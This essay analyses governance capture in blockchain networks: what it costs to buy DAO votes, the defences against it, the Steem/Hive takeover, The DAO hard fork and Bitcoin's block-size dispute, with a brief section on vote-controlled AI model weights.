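Suppose an attacker expects N votes against a proposal and the quorum is Q. The attacker needs *n* votes, where *n* is the larger of Q and N + 1. If each vote costs *c* and the attacker can take assets worth V, capture pays when

*n* × *c* < V.

The cost *c* is rarely the full price of a token, because the attacker can usually sell the tokens afterwards or return them to a lender. In the invented network Alder, tokens cost $2 each and the quorum is four million votes. Suppose its treasury holds $30 million in dollar-pegged tokens. The table shows the attacker's cost if five million votes oppose the theft, as many as opposed Ines's proposal, and the cost if alarmed members cast 40 million votes against it.

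| How the attacker gets the votes | Cost with 5 million against | Cost with 40 million against |
|---|---|---|
| Buys tokens that become worthless | $10 million | $80 million |
| Buys tokens and resells them at half price | $5 million | $40 million |
| Borrows tokens for ten days at 10% a year | $27,000 | $219,000 |

High turnout makes the theft unprofitable for an attacker who buys tokens, but not for one who borrows them. In practice a borrower would struggle to find 40 million tokens, because lenders would need to be offering 40% of the supply, and the loan would require collateral worth more than the tokens. Buying that many would also drive up the price. These limits protect a DAO with high turnout much better than one where five million votes are enough to win. The collateral requirement did not protect Beanstalk, because the attacker's loan was so short that it needed no collateral.

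After the attack, a coalition of delegates at Compound set out to raise turnout. PGov, Doo_StableLab and AranaDigital report in *Renewing the Compound Governance Working Group (GWG)* that the DAO lent the votes of 250,000 COMP to eight active participants, and that average turnout rose from 508,000 to 713,000 votes. At the July 2024 price, the tokens needed to outvote everyone who usually took part would have cost $24 million before the change, almost exactly the value of the grant, and $34 million after it. But the increase came from treasury votes lent to eight chosen delegates, so it made capture more expensive without bringing in many more people.

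Feichtinger and colleagues compared 26 DAOs and found that the treasury was often worth more than all the tokens delegated for voting. It was rarely worth more when they excluded the DAO's own tokens, which would lose value in an attack. Most DAOs in their sample were therefore not obviously profitable to attack, but the exceptions can suffer severe losses. According to QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026), an attacker spent about $4.4 million in July 2026 on just over 1% of BONK's circulating supply and used it to take $21.2 million from BonkDAO. The stolen funds were in BONK, so their value depended on finding buyers.

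Term Finance, a lending business, lost about $8.5 million in August 2026 to an attacker who had spent roughly $1,200. Each of its vaults had its own DAO, but depositors had to convert their shares into voting tokens before they could vote, and almost none had. The quorum was a percentage of the converted tokens. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) shows that half an ether bought over 90% of the votes in the largest vault.

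### Buying votes without buying tokens

An attacker can also pay holders for their votes while the holders keep their tokens. Paladin Lending offered this as an ordinary service. Holders deposited tokens in a pool, and customers paid a fee to direct the votes for a time but could not sell the tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues found too few tokens in Paladin's pools for an attack that relied on Paladin alone.

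Small holders have reason to sell their votes cheaply. Suppose a holder of 100 Alder tokens, worth $200, would lose $100 if an attack succeeded, and those tokens' votes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result. Selling the votes then costs the holder an expected one cent, so ten cents is a good offer. At that price, the attacker could buy five million votes from 50,000 holders for $5,000. If the attack succeeded, those holders would lose $5 million in total, even though each had acted sensibly.

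Delegates may be even cheaper to bribe, since they vote with tokens that other people own and lose little if the price falls. But most are publicly known, at least under a pseudonym, so taking a bribe risks their reputation and sometimes prosecution. Secrecy would weaken that deterrent. The computer scientist Philip Daian and colleagues described a "dark DAO", a vote-buying scheme that runs on smart contracts but hides who has sold votes and how many. One version keeps the seller's key inside sealed hardware that lets the seller do anything with the tokens except vote against the buyer's instructions. Other voters would see ordinary ballots from ordinary accounts and have no warning. Researchers have published working prototypes, but Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no dark DAO in use by 2024. That is weak evidence that none existed, since dark DAOs are designed to avoid detection.

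Insiders may be able to buy votes with the DAO's own money. In September 2026 a Compound member accused the Compound Foundation of spending 8.42 million DAI, a dollar-pegged token, from old reserves to buy 344,780 COMP tokens. The member said the foundation then used those tokens to vote for two proposals, including a $14 million transfer to itself. The foundation replied that the tokens still belonged to the DAO and that the members had left it free to decide how to use the money. Harrison (2026), in *Compound Foundation accused of 'misappropriating' DAO funds*, notes that the foundation did not address the votes, and that both proposals would have passed without them.

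### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is a snapshot, a record of balances taken before voting starts. It defeats flash loans because the borrower has to return the tokens before they can count as votes. It delays voting by a few days at most. Pahari and colleagues examined 24 DAOs with on-chain voting and found that 11 wait between one and seven days. A snapshot does little to stop a patient buyer such as the Golden Boys, and it lets people who have since sold their tokens still vote.

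Late votes are almost as easy to deal with. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and on the last day Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. Pahari and colleagues think Proposal 289 would probably have failed under either rule. That is plausible, since opponents fell short by fewer than 50,000 votes. But they would still have had to find those votes over a weekend.

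A timelock has a bigger drawback, because it also delays repairs. In 2022 a faulty upgrade at Compound froze a market worth $830 million until a correction had passed through governance. The delay is useful only if somebody can act during it. Term Finance had a seven-day delay and let depositors veto changes, but five veto votes in the previous year had drawn no voters. Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* describes how the attacker disguised malicious proposals as vetoes, and how the first to take effect cut the delay to zero. By the time the largest depositor had converted enough shares to outvote the attacker, the money had been gone for more than an hour.

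Vetoes have the best record of stopping takeovers. Pahari and colleagues count ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. A veto works only if its holders are watching; Yuan Finance had one, and nobody used it. It also concentrates control, because a few signatories can overrule any majority, honest or not. After the attack on Compound, the DAO gave a community multisig a veto with an expiry date. The power lapsed in February 2025, and members had to vote to restore it. In February 2026 the Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) proposed extending it to 2030. The change took effect, so an emergency power first granted for months at a time now has a four-year term.

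ENS adopted a narrower safeguard after an audit found a risk of capture. It delegated four million tokens to a contract that can only vote against proposals, and later added a council that can veto them.

Raising the quorum forces an attacker to buy more votes, but it also makes honest proposals fail. About 8% of Compound's proposals missed the quorum in the year before it raised turnout, and the people who managed its risks had to submit them again. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the lending project Abracadabra could not get enough votes to close itself down, so it cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million and passed the proposal on the second attempt. Compound's quorum was 400,000 votes, which a group with 682,000 could meet on its own.

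Token holders have sometimes stopped an attack by themselves. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) says that holders at Reserve, another project, voted down a proposal nearly identical to BonkDAO's within 24 hours. Hypernative sells the monitoring service that Reserve used. At Indexed Finance in 2023, members narrowly outvoted one attacker. When a second attacker bought more tokens, members already had a proposal under way that would have made the remaining funds permanently inaccessible to everyone, and it would have taken effect first. The second attacker backed down in return for about $10,000.

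A DAO can also reduce V, for example by barring any single proposal from spending the whole treasury. An attacker then has to win several votes, and the first one alerts the other members, but members' own large projects also need several votes.

### The price of a vote over an AI model

A treasury is worth about the same to every thief, so a DAO can estimate what it has to protect. The value of control over an AI model depends on who wants it. Suppose Alder keeps its weights private, a comparable model would cost $300 million to train, and a vote can order the weights sent to a new operator. A competitor could gain $300 million by winning that vote, which would cost $10 million if there were five million opposing votes and $80 million if there were 40 million. The higher turnout would have protected the treasury from a buyer, but it would not protect the model. Someone who wants the model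 to answer dangerous questions might pay more than any competitor, and would not be deterred by a fall in the token's price.

Open weights remove part of this prize, since nobody needs to buy votes to get a model that anyone can download. Control of the official version would still be valuable if operators install whatever is listed in the registry. A buyer could use the vote to distribute an altered model to every user, much as the Tornado Cash attacker put new code at an approved address. Tornado's voters could have found the extra function by comparing two short texts, whereas Alder's would have to compare billions of numbers. A fingerprint would prove only that operators had received the file voters approved, not that the model was safe.

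Alder would also find it harder to undo a mistake, because a buyer who has copied private weights keeps them regardless of any later vote. Humpy could cancel the grant because the tokens had not yet moved, and the Tornado Cash attacker could give up the false votes.

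## Steem and Hive: a purchased network and the community that left

In March 2020 a coalition took over an entire blockchain, Steem. The votes at Beanstalk, Tornado Cash and Compound had given the winners control only of a program running on someone else's blockchain. Steem, launched in 2016, recorded blog posts as well as payments and paid people in its own token, STEEM, for posts that other users voted up. Its main application was Steemit, a website similar to Reddit. Steemit Inc., the company behind the site, had mined about a fifth of all STEEM for itself at launch, with what critics called an unfair advantage. Early in 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought the company and got those tokens with it.

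### Thirty votes for every token

Steem's validators were called witnesses. Token holders elected twenty of them, and a twenty-first place rotated among the runners-up. Witnesses earned tokens for producing blocks, and seventeen of them together could change the software or freeze an account. Token holders had to stake their STEEM to vote, and they could name a proxy to vote for them. Anyone who withdrew their stake received it in thirteen weekly instalments.

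A holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and each received the full weight of the holder's stake. Someone with 1,000 staked tokens could give 1,000 votes to each of twenty candidates, one for every elected seat. A coalition could therefore fill all the seats without owning most of the tokens, as long as each of its twenty candidates got more votes than the most popular existing witness.

*How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues) works out the best strategy for each side when the defenders cooperate. Since 17 witnesses must agree to any change, the defenders can block changes by holding four of the twenty elected seats. If they have 100 million tokens, Steem's rule lets them give 100 million votes to each of four candidates, but an attacker with slightly more than 100 million tokens can outvote them with each of 17 candidates. If each token counted for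 only one candidate, the defenders could give each of their four 25 million votes, and the attacker would need over 425 million tokens to beat that with 17 candidates. Steem's rule therefore cut the stake needed for a takeover by more than three quarters.

But a limit of one vote is stricter than necessary. Jeong (2020), in *Centralized Decentralization*, found that allowing fewer votes makes a takeover more expensive only up to a point. In this example, a limit of four votes works as well. The defenders could again put 100 million votes behind each of their four candidates, and the attacker, whose tokens would each count four times, would still need 425 million tokens.

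Steem's voters were less organized than these imaginary defenders, and many supported candidates with little chance of a seat. In *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*, Li, Xu and Duan (2023) found that holders had staked only about half of all STEEM, which left a large reserve for a newcomer to use, and that a single voter could already change up to a fifth of the seats. A year before the takeover, Li and Palanisamy (2019) had warned in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* that a few big shareholders might control the witnesses.

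### The freeze and the exchanges' votes

Former witnesses told CoinDesk (*Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun*) that Steemit Inc. had always committed not to vote with its tokens. Sun had made no such commitment, and TRON had talked publicly of a token swap that might move Steem's users to TRON's blockchain. Most of the witnesses therefore installed a software change that stopped five company accounts from voting or from selling, transferring or unstaking their tokens. *Wolf Witness Statement* (2020) dates the change to 23 February, while the company dates it to 22 February. Sun put the frozen amount at 65 million STEEM, worth about $13 million.

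The response came on 2 March and took 44 minutes, according to a reconstruction from the blockchain by Li and colleagues. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts staked $7.47 million worth of STEEM and, together with six others, named the same proxy. Over the next eight minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had almost no previous support, and every leading witness fell 20 places. In the last nine minutes, the new witnesses lifted the freeze, and the company immediately used its tokens to vote for them too.

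The newly staked tokens came from three exchanges: Binance, Huobi and Poloniex (which Sun partly owned). The Block's *Tron takeover?* put their stake at more than 42 million STEEM. Most of it presumably belonged to customers, as CoinDesk (2020) pointed out, and the new witnesses' enormous vote totals came from very few accounts. Capture cost the coalition almost nothing per vote, because the exchanges already held the tokens. In a comment that DSHR's Blog (2020) reproduces, Buterin called it a "de facto bribe attack", meaning that the exchanges had given holders convenience and taken their votes in return. Customers also risked delayed withdrawals, since an exchange can't quickly pay out deposits it has staked.

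Everyone on Steem could see that the exchanges held these tokens. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that people had regarded the exchanges as neutral and such a takeover as only theoretically possible. One supporter of the freeze later admitted that the group had discussed also freezing exchanges' accounts, but could not believe that exchanges would take part in a takeover.

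Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said the exchange had thought the vote was for a routine upgrade and had received no money. By the next day Binance and Huobi had withdrawn their votes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020), and Steemit Inc.'s lead blockchain developer and head of communications had resigned. Public protest made the two exchanges back down within about a day, but this had little effect on the result, because the coalition had needed their votes only until it could unfreeze the company's tokens. Poloniex kept voting for another two and a half months.

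Steem's users also fought back by voting. A respected member published a list of candidates to support, and within a day people made nearly 40,000 changes to their votes and proxies, a hundred times the usual number. Ten days after the takeover, every candidate on the list ranked in the top 25. Li and colleagues measured the effect by crediting each block to the voters who had elected its producer, in proportion to their stake. Before the takeover, it took 49 voters to account for half of the blocks. The number fell to 2 on 2 March and recovered to about 13 by the middle of the month, by which time the old witnesses and their supporters had regained influence but not control.

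### A broken promise or a confiscation

The witnesses defended the freeze in their *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* by arguing that Steemit Inc. had repeatedly promised to reserve its tokens for developing Steem, most clearly in a 2017 roadmap, and that people had joined the network trusting this promise. They called the freeze temporary and reversible, and invited anyone who disagreed to vote them out. One leading witness, who ran a different version of the software, argued in *Witness Update* that the tokens "had strings attached" whether or not TRON knew this when it bought them.

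In a post that ForkLog quotes, Sun replied that he had bought the tokens and that the witnesses had violated "the sanctity of private property". The company's *An Open Letter to the Community* (2020) said that the freeze might be criminal and the same group could do this to any member on any terms. Some ordinary users agreed. In replies to the witnesses' statement, several asked why anyone would invest in a network where twenty people could take away a purchase. Another user asked in return why anyone would invest in one whose witnesses Sun could choose alone.

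The promise justifies a ban on voting better than it justifies the witnesses' freeze. Steemit Inc. had always meant to spend its tokens on development, and the freeze blocked all transfers. Supporters answered that the company could otherwise have unstaked its tokens and voted with them from new accounts. Critics pointed out that unstaking took thirteen weeks, which would have given the witnesses plenty of warning. Even the first instalments, however, would have given a new account a very large vote. The witnesses also had a personal interest, since they would lose paid positions if the company voted. They set no date for the freeze to end.

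Steemit Inc. could have avoided the dispute years earlier by giving up the voting rights of the accounts in question. Steem's software already allowed this, as a user noted under the company's letter. The company never did it, so the promise depended on whoever owned the company.

Sun's side did not keep its promises well. Sun said on 3 March that taking over the network had never been the intention and that all parties would withdraw their votes. The company's letter promised to return governance to the community after four to six weeks. In the records Li and colleagues analysed, the company's main account kept electing witnesses for about six months, and 20 newcomers still firmly held the seats a year after the takeover.

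A similar conflict on the EOSIO blockchain ended without a takeover. In December 2021 Block.one, the company that had launched EOSIO, planned to transfer its founders' tokens to another company, and EOSIO's block producers stopped Block.one from controlling the tokens. Li and colleagues attribute the outcome to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers, but the stake was also much smaller than in the Steem case, at about 6% of the supply.

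### The split and the reprisals

The two sides met on 11 March without reaching agreement. On 20 March the old witnesses and more than 30 developers launched Hive, a copy of Steem with its own token. Accounts, passwords, posts and balances carried over, so users only had to log in. Hive's founders also added a 30-day delay before newly staked tokens could vote for witnesses. With that delay, the takeover of 2 March could not have happened in an afternoon.

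*Announcing the Launch of Hive Blockchain* said that the new tokens would not go to Steemit Inc. or to people who had "actively contributed to (and publicly declared support for)" the centralization of Steem. Users repeatedly asked in the replies for a list of the excluded accounts. The May edition of *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, written by Steem's new witnesses, reported that Hive withheld 83.2 million tokens, or 23% of the supply, from 326 users. If 65 million of these belonged to Steemit Inc., Hive withheld about 18 million from the other users. The new witnesses had an interest in making Hive look bad, but CoinDesk (2020) gives the same total. The new witnesses also wrote that many of the excluded users had voted for more than five of the witnesses who now ran Hive.

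When Ethereum split in 2016 and Bitcoin in 2017, ordinary holders kept their balances on both networks. Hive's founders could argue that they were giving away a new token and owed it to nobody. The new witnesses objected that Hive was a copy and that its ledger recorded the excluded users' tokens being moved out of their accounts. The argument for excluding the company's tokens was the same as for the freeze, and Hive could hardly have escaped Sun's control if it had included them. Excluding individual supporters is much harder to defend, because no promise covered their stakes.

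In early April, Steem's new witnesses in turn froze eight of their opponents' accounts, which held 17.6 million STEEM worth about $3.2 million (CoinDesk, *Steem Witnesses Freeze $3.2M in Latest Tit-for-Tat With Hard Fork Insurgents*, 2020). They later argued that this freeze, unlike the one in February, had been publicly announced beforehand and responded to an actual event, the Hive split. On 20 May they seized 23.6 million STEEM from 64 accounts, whose owners they accused of threatening the blockchain or helping to take other users' property. CoinDesk (2020) reported that they had announced the seizure only two days before. No court or independent body examined the accusations beforehand, and all 64 owners received the same penalty.

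Somebody then diverted the seized tokens to the exchange Bittrex, hoping that it would return them to their owners, but Bittrex announced that it would send them back to a Steem wallet. Its co-founder Richie Lai explained in CoinDesk's *Caught Up in Steem Squabble, Bittrex to Return Tokens* (2020) that the exchange only interprets the blockchain, whose consensus had moved the funds "regardless of how it was reached". Bittrex treated control of Steem as settled after two other exchanges, Binance and Huobi, had helped to decide it.

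### What each network kept

Most of the people who had run Steem left it. All 27 of the leading block producers from before the takeover stopped producing on Steem within two months, and 25 of them continued on Hive. Most of Steem's largest voters also left within a month or two. Control was more concentrated on both networks than it had been on the old one, especially on Steem. On the old network, 49 voters had accounted for half of the blocks. After the split, the figure was 29 on Hive and five on Steem, and a large gap between the two remained a year later. Steem also became slightly less reliable, producing about 360 fewer blocks a day than Hive in the year after the split, out of a possible 28,800.

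The token's price was less affected. A leading witness told The Block that Steemit Inc. had "nearly zero value now" (*Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun's Steemit*, 2020). But the dollar values in these reports imply that STEEM traded at about 18 cents on the day of the takeover, the same in early April, and between 21 and 27 cents in late May. The token kept its value for at least two months after the network lost most of its witnesses and largest voters, so buyers did not punish Sun for driving them out. Steemit was still online in 2026.

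An ordinary user lost little by leaving, since they gained a balance on Hive and could keep or sell the one they had on Steem. The community could take the software, the posts and the ledger, which were all public, but not Steem's name, its website or the money Steemit Inc. had set aside for development. The 64 people whose accounts the new witnesses emptied could still use Hive but lost what they held on Steem, and the 326 excluded users lost their share of the new network.

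People who kept their STEEM on an exchange had the least say. The exchange decided how to vote with their tokens, and they also needed its cooperation to receive anything on Hive. Hive's launch announcement warned that if an exchange joined any emergency change to Steem before the split, its customers would get nothing.

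## Ethereum in 2016 and Bitcoin in 2017: two contested forks

Hive's founders split from their network as dissenters on Ethereum and Bitcoin had done a few years earlier, but nobody had bought control of those two networks. Ethereum's members disagreed about whether the network should take back stolen money, and Bitcoin's about how many payments it should carry. Neither network had binding votes by token holders. Both relied at the time on miners, who do the work of validators but whose influence depends on computing power rather than staked tokens. All participants also chose which software to run, so a change took effect only for those who installed it.

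### The theft from The DAO

The German company Slock.it built The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum whose name became the general term for such organizations. Investors received 100 tokens for each ether they paid in, and would vote on which projects to finance. The fund opened on 30 April 2016 and took in money for four weeks. DuPont (2017) estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 people contributed almost 12 million ether, about 14% of all ether in existence. Just before the fund closed to new money, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016), in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"*, warned that its voting rules gave investors reasons not to vote for what they preferred.

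The attacker used a different weakness. Investors who disagreed with the majority could "split" from the fund and take their ether to a new one, called a child DAO. The software paid out the ether before reducing the investor's balance. A program that received a payment could therefore request another before the first request finished, and the fund would pay again because the balance had not changed. Someone entitled to 10 ether could collect 200 by nesting twenty requests.

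The developers knew about this kind of bug by 12 June, according to WithSecure (2016), but Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's creators, announced that the fund was not at risk. The developers wrote a fix that swapped two lines of code. It could not help the existing fund because nobody could edit a contract that was already running (Junion, 2021, *The DAO hack*).

On 17 June the attacker took 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the fund, worth about $53 million. The attacker could not spend it yet because it was held in a child DAO. No one could propose a payment from a child DAO for the first 27 days, and a proposed payment had to wait two more weeks before it could go out. Ethereum's developers therefore had 41 days to respond.

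Some of them, calling themselves the Robin Hood group, acted without waiting for a change to Ethereum. When other attackers began to drain the fund four days later, the group used the same bug to withdraw ether before they could. Large investors gave the group tokens to speed up its withdrawals, and it moved 7.2 million ether into a child DAO for safekeeping.

### A failed freeze and a one-day poll

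*CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), posted on the day of the theft, described a proposed soft fork, a rule change that only narrows what a network accepts. Miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children, which would freeze the stolen ether without undoing any past transaction. The developers released the software a week later and asked miners to decide, as *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) announced. Miners would vote by adjusting the limit on computation in each block. Several large mining pools, which combine many miners' machines and share the rewards, polled their members, according to *Ethereum Soft Fork Voting Commences* (ForkLog, 2016).

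On 28 June the researchers' blog Hacking Distributed (2016) described a flaw in the freeze. Users normally pay miners for the computation their transactions need. Under the freeze, miners would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO, and if it did, they would discard it without collecting a fee. Anyone could have swamped the network with free work. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, suggested that the community vote against the freeze until the developers had a better solution, and the developers abandoned the freeze.

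They turned to a hard fork, a change that older software rejects as invalid. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), dated 15 July, specified a fork that would move all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a refund contract, where investors could exchange 100 tokens for one ether. The fork would change those balances directly, without rewinding the ledger, so everyone else's transactions would stand. Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supported the developers, nor anyone else could make the decision alone. A poll on the website Carbonvote would therefore determine whether Geth, the leading version of Ethereum's software, joined the fork by default.

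Carbonvote gave each ether one vote. According to the Wikipedia article *Ethereum Classic*, holders voted with 4.54 million of the 82.05 million ether in existence, a turnout of 5.5%, and 87% of the votes were in favour of the fork. A quarter of the favourable votes, about a million, came from a single address. That was 1.7 times as many as all the votes against. Without that address, 84% of the votes would still have been in favour.

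Kathleen Breitman complained in Bitcoin Magazine's *Why Ethereum’s Hard Fork Will Cause Problems in the Coming Year* that the poll closed less than 24 hours after the announcement. She was developing Tezos, a rival network with binding on-chain votes, so she had an interest in criticizing Ethereum's process. But her complaint is sound. A holder travelling that day could easily have missed the poll, and the result is poor evidence of what the other 94.5% wanted.

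The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners had followed it. The refund contract had already returned about 4.5 million ether.

Some opponents of the fork continued to run the original network under the name Ethereum Classic. Within days, the exchange Poloniex listed the network's coin, ETC, so miners could sell what they earned. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now had an equal number of coins on each network. At first, someone could copy a payment from one network to the other, so an unwary owner who spent ether could lose ETC as well. Six days after the fork, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) published instructions for separating the two coins.

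The thief kept 3.6 million ETC, worth about $7 million at the time. Ethereum Classic still operates, but *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (Sirer, 2026) puts its value at far less than 1% of Ethereum's.

### Whether code is law

Many opponents of the fork held that "code is law". In the version that Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) summarize, somebody who exploits a program breaks no law, because the program is the law. On this view, the investors had accepted The DAO's code as their contract, and the attacker did only what the code allowed. By the same reasoning, the Robin Hood group was entitled to keep the 7.2 million ether that it took and later returned. Regulators did not accept that code had replaced the law. A year after the fork, the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's token sale had violated securities law, according to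 The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* (2024).

A better argument against the fork was that it set a precedent. In *'Will ETH Survive?'*, Shin (2022) reconstructs a private Skype conversation between Ethereum's developers and exchange operators in the first hours after the theft. Philip Potter of the exchange Bitfinex said that the problem was The DAO's and not Ethereum's, and that governments would demand more reversals once they saw that pressure could produce one. Tristan D'Agosta of Poloniex thought that an unreliable blockchain would frighten the market more than the theft would. Supporters of Ethereum Classic promised a network "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference" in their declaration of independence. Someone can accept this argument and still think the attacker was a thief, because a ban on all reversals protects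 users from whoever would otherwise choose which payments to reverse.

Supporters of the fork replied that the theft was wrong and probably illegal, and that people should have the final say over a faulty program. They also feared for the network. The price of ether fell from $20 to $13 after the attack, and Dino Mark, one of the three people who had called for a moratorium, predicted that it would fall to 50 cents if the thief sold millions of coins. The refund took nothing from innocent buyers, because the thief had not yet been able to sell any ether. But some supporters had money at stake. Breitman pointed out that several people at the Ethereum Foundation owned DAO tokens, but did not accuse them of bad faith.

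According to Ethereum Classic's website, the fork was unnecessary because investors could have recovered the money without it. This is partly right, because on Ethereum Classic, where nobody altered the ledger, the Robin Hood group still controlled the coins it had rescued. It first tried to exchange 2.9 million ETC for ether through Poloniex, which froze most of them and later returned them. The group then set up a refund for The DAO's investors. So without a fork, investors could have recovered about two thirds of the ether that the thief and the group had taken, but only the fork could recover the thief's share against the thief's will.

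### Who decided for Ethereum

Ethereum's developers wrote the change, set its date, and chose the polling method and what the poll would decide. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the episode as an emergency intervention that a small group coordinated and that miners, exchanges and users ratified by adopting it. They had a real choice, since anyone could stay on the old network by adding one option when starting Geth, and miners with about 15% of the computing power did not join the new one. But Geth joined the new network by default, and defaults matter a great deal when most people have no time to study the question.

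This informal power continued after the emergency. Fracassi, Khoja and Schär, in *Decentralized Crypto Governance?*, found that ten people had proposed 68% of the changes to Ethereum's core rules that took effect. On average, ten people also wrote 80% of the changes to each version of the software. The concentration had slowly decreased, and thousands of people took part in the discussions. These were public, so the developers were easier to identify and question than the anonymous voters at Compound. But users could not vote to replace the developers and could only stop installing their software.

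In *Notes on Blockchain Governance*, Buterin (2017) acknowledged the danger of leaving decisions to core developers, who may care more about abstract ideas than about everyday problems such as transaction fees. But he preferred advisory polls to binding ones, and wanted people to weigh a token vote alongside the developers' views, the project's published plans and other kinds of poll. An advisory poll is easier to defend against capture. Carbonvote excluded known exchanges' addresses, and users could have ignored the result if they thought someone had bought it, whereas on Steem the exchanges' votes took effect before anyone could object.

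### Bitcoin's block size dispute

Bitcoin adds a block of transactions to its ledger about every ten minutes, and each block could originally contain no more than one megabyte. As Bitcoin became more popular, users had to compete for space by paying higher fees. According to Atlas21, the "big blockers" wanted to raise the limit to 8 megabytes or more. Their opponents feared that larger blocks would make it too expensive for ordinary people to run a full node, a computer that checks every block and rejects any that break the rules. Fewer people could then check what the miners were doing.

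*An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* (Notland, Nowostawski and Li, 2023) covers 34 rule changes in Bitcoin and an offshoot, using developers' discussions and the blockchain itself. Between 2015 and 2018, miners failed several times to raise the limit on block size. They showed support for a proposal by marking the blocks they produced, and the most popular proposal reached just over 60% of blocks when it needed 75%. Gavin Andresen, who had taken over as lead developer from Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, also wanted larger blocks. He said in 2015 that he might have to "throw my weight around" and tell anyone who disagreed to find another project, but this did not work.

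In December 2015 the developers of Bitcoin Core, the dominant version of the software, proposed Segregated Witness, or SegWit. It moved the signatures that authorize payments into a part of the block that did not count towards the old limit, which left room for more payments. SegWit was a soft fork, so older software would still accept the new blocks. But 95% of blocks had to signal support before it could activate, and by the spring of 2017 only about 30% did.

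The high threshold was meant to prevent a split, but it gave a veto to any group with just over 5% of the computing power. Some miners may have had a commercial reason to use that veto. *An Overview of Forks and Coordination in Blockchain Development* (2021) notes that Bitmain, a maker of mining machines, owned a patent on a technique for faster mining that was of limited use with SegWit.

On 23 May 2017 Digital Currency Group, an investment firm, published a compromise that became known as the New York Agreement. Under the plan, called SegWit2x, SegWit would take effect once 80% of the mining power supported it, and a hard fork to 2-megabyte blocks would follow within six months. According to Brave New Coin's *Segwit2x, ‘The New York Agreement’*, 58 companies in 22 countries backed the agreement and claimed to represent 83% of Bitcoin's mining power and 20.5 million wallets. No Bitcoin Core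 developers signed it, according to LearnBitcoin's *New York Agreement (NYA)*.

Some users were already trying to force SegWit through on their own. An anonymous developer had published software that, from 1 August, would reject every block that did not signal support for SegWit. Software that rejects a block also rejects the new bitcoins its miner earned, so if enough users and exchanges ran it, miners who refused to signal would be paid in coins that few people accepted. If only a minority ran it, they could split the network and lower the price for everyone. Two leading Bitcoin Core developers, one of them SegWit's main author, opposed the plan because of this risk.

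On 20 July, less than two weeks before the users' deadline, miners' support for a temporary rule to reject blocks that did not signal for SegWit reached its 80% threshold. Support for SegWit itself reached the original 95% threshold on 8 August, and SegWit took effect on 24 August. The organizers of SegWit2x later took credit for breaking the deadlock, but CryptoCoinsNews called the agreement's role debatable. The agreement and the approaching deadline both gave miners a reason to act, so the timing cannot show which mattered more.

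Big blockers who rejected SegWit launched a rival network, Bitcoin Cash, on 1 August, and owners of bitcoin received equal balances on it. The signatories of the New York Agreement still planned to double Bitcoin's block size in mid-November. On 8 November, about a week before the date, Mike Belshe of the wallet company BitGo and five other organizers suspended the plan. *Segwit2x Final Steps* (Carvalho, 2017) reproduces their message, in which they wrote that they had not built enough consensus and that going on could divide the community. A group called bitPico claimed to have 30% of the mining power and vowed to carry out the fork anyway (bitPico, 2017, in *Segwit2x Final Steps*), but no important rival network resulted.

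### Why most of the mining power was not enough

The same coalition succeeded with SegWit and failed with larger blocks partly because SegWit was a soft fork and larger blocks required a hard fork. Bitcoin's software follows the chain of valid blocks that took the most computing work. If miners with 80% of the computing power adopt a stricter rule, older software still accepts their blocks, and their chain grows four times as fast as the other miners' chain, so everyone follows it. The remaining 20% must adopt the rule or lose their rewards.

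If those same miners produce 2-megabyte blocks instead, older software rejects each one, however much work went into it, and follows the other 20% of miners. The majority would be working on a separate network, and the value of their coins would depend on whether anyone wanted to buy them. Their departure would still do considerable damage to the old network. With only a fifth of its computing power, it would produce a block about every 50 minutes. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of mining only every 2,016 blocks, so the slowdown could last up to ten weeks.

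The failed attempt to change Bitcoin's rules in 2017 is the strongest evidence from either network in favour of decentralized governance. Companies that claimed most of the mining power and millions of customers' wallets had a public plan, working software and a date, but they could not change a rule that many users wanted to keep. Even a majority of Bitcoin's miners can only offer blocks, which other people's computers can refuse. On Steem, by contrast, a coalition with enough tokens replaced the leading witnesses in under an hour.

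Alternatively, Bitcoin Core's developers may have won the dispute, rather than the users. Bitcoin Magazine predicted soon after the New York Agreement that Core was very unlikely to adopt the larger blocks, because they were contentious. Anyone who wanted them therefore had to install competing software, while anyone who did nothing kept the old limit. Core's developers could block the change by leaving it out of the dominant software, so defaults gave them the same advantage as Ethereum's developers.

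Bitcoin's developers could not impose their preferences, though. Their SegWit proposal was stuck for well over a year, and users went ahead with the August deadline against their advice. Notland and colleagues conclude that the concentration of developers and miners has "no noticeable impact" on how widely decision-making power is spread. That conclusion is too strong, because their study also shows that few people can judge a proposed change. In one case, six people left ten comments on a change to the rules for digital signatures, and anyone who was not an expert in cryptography had to trust them.

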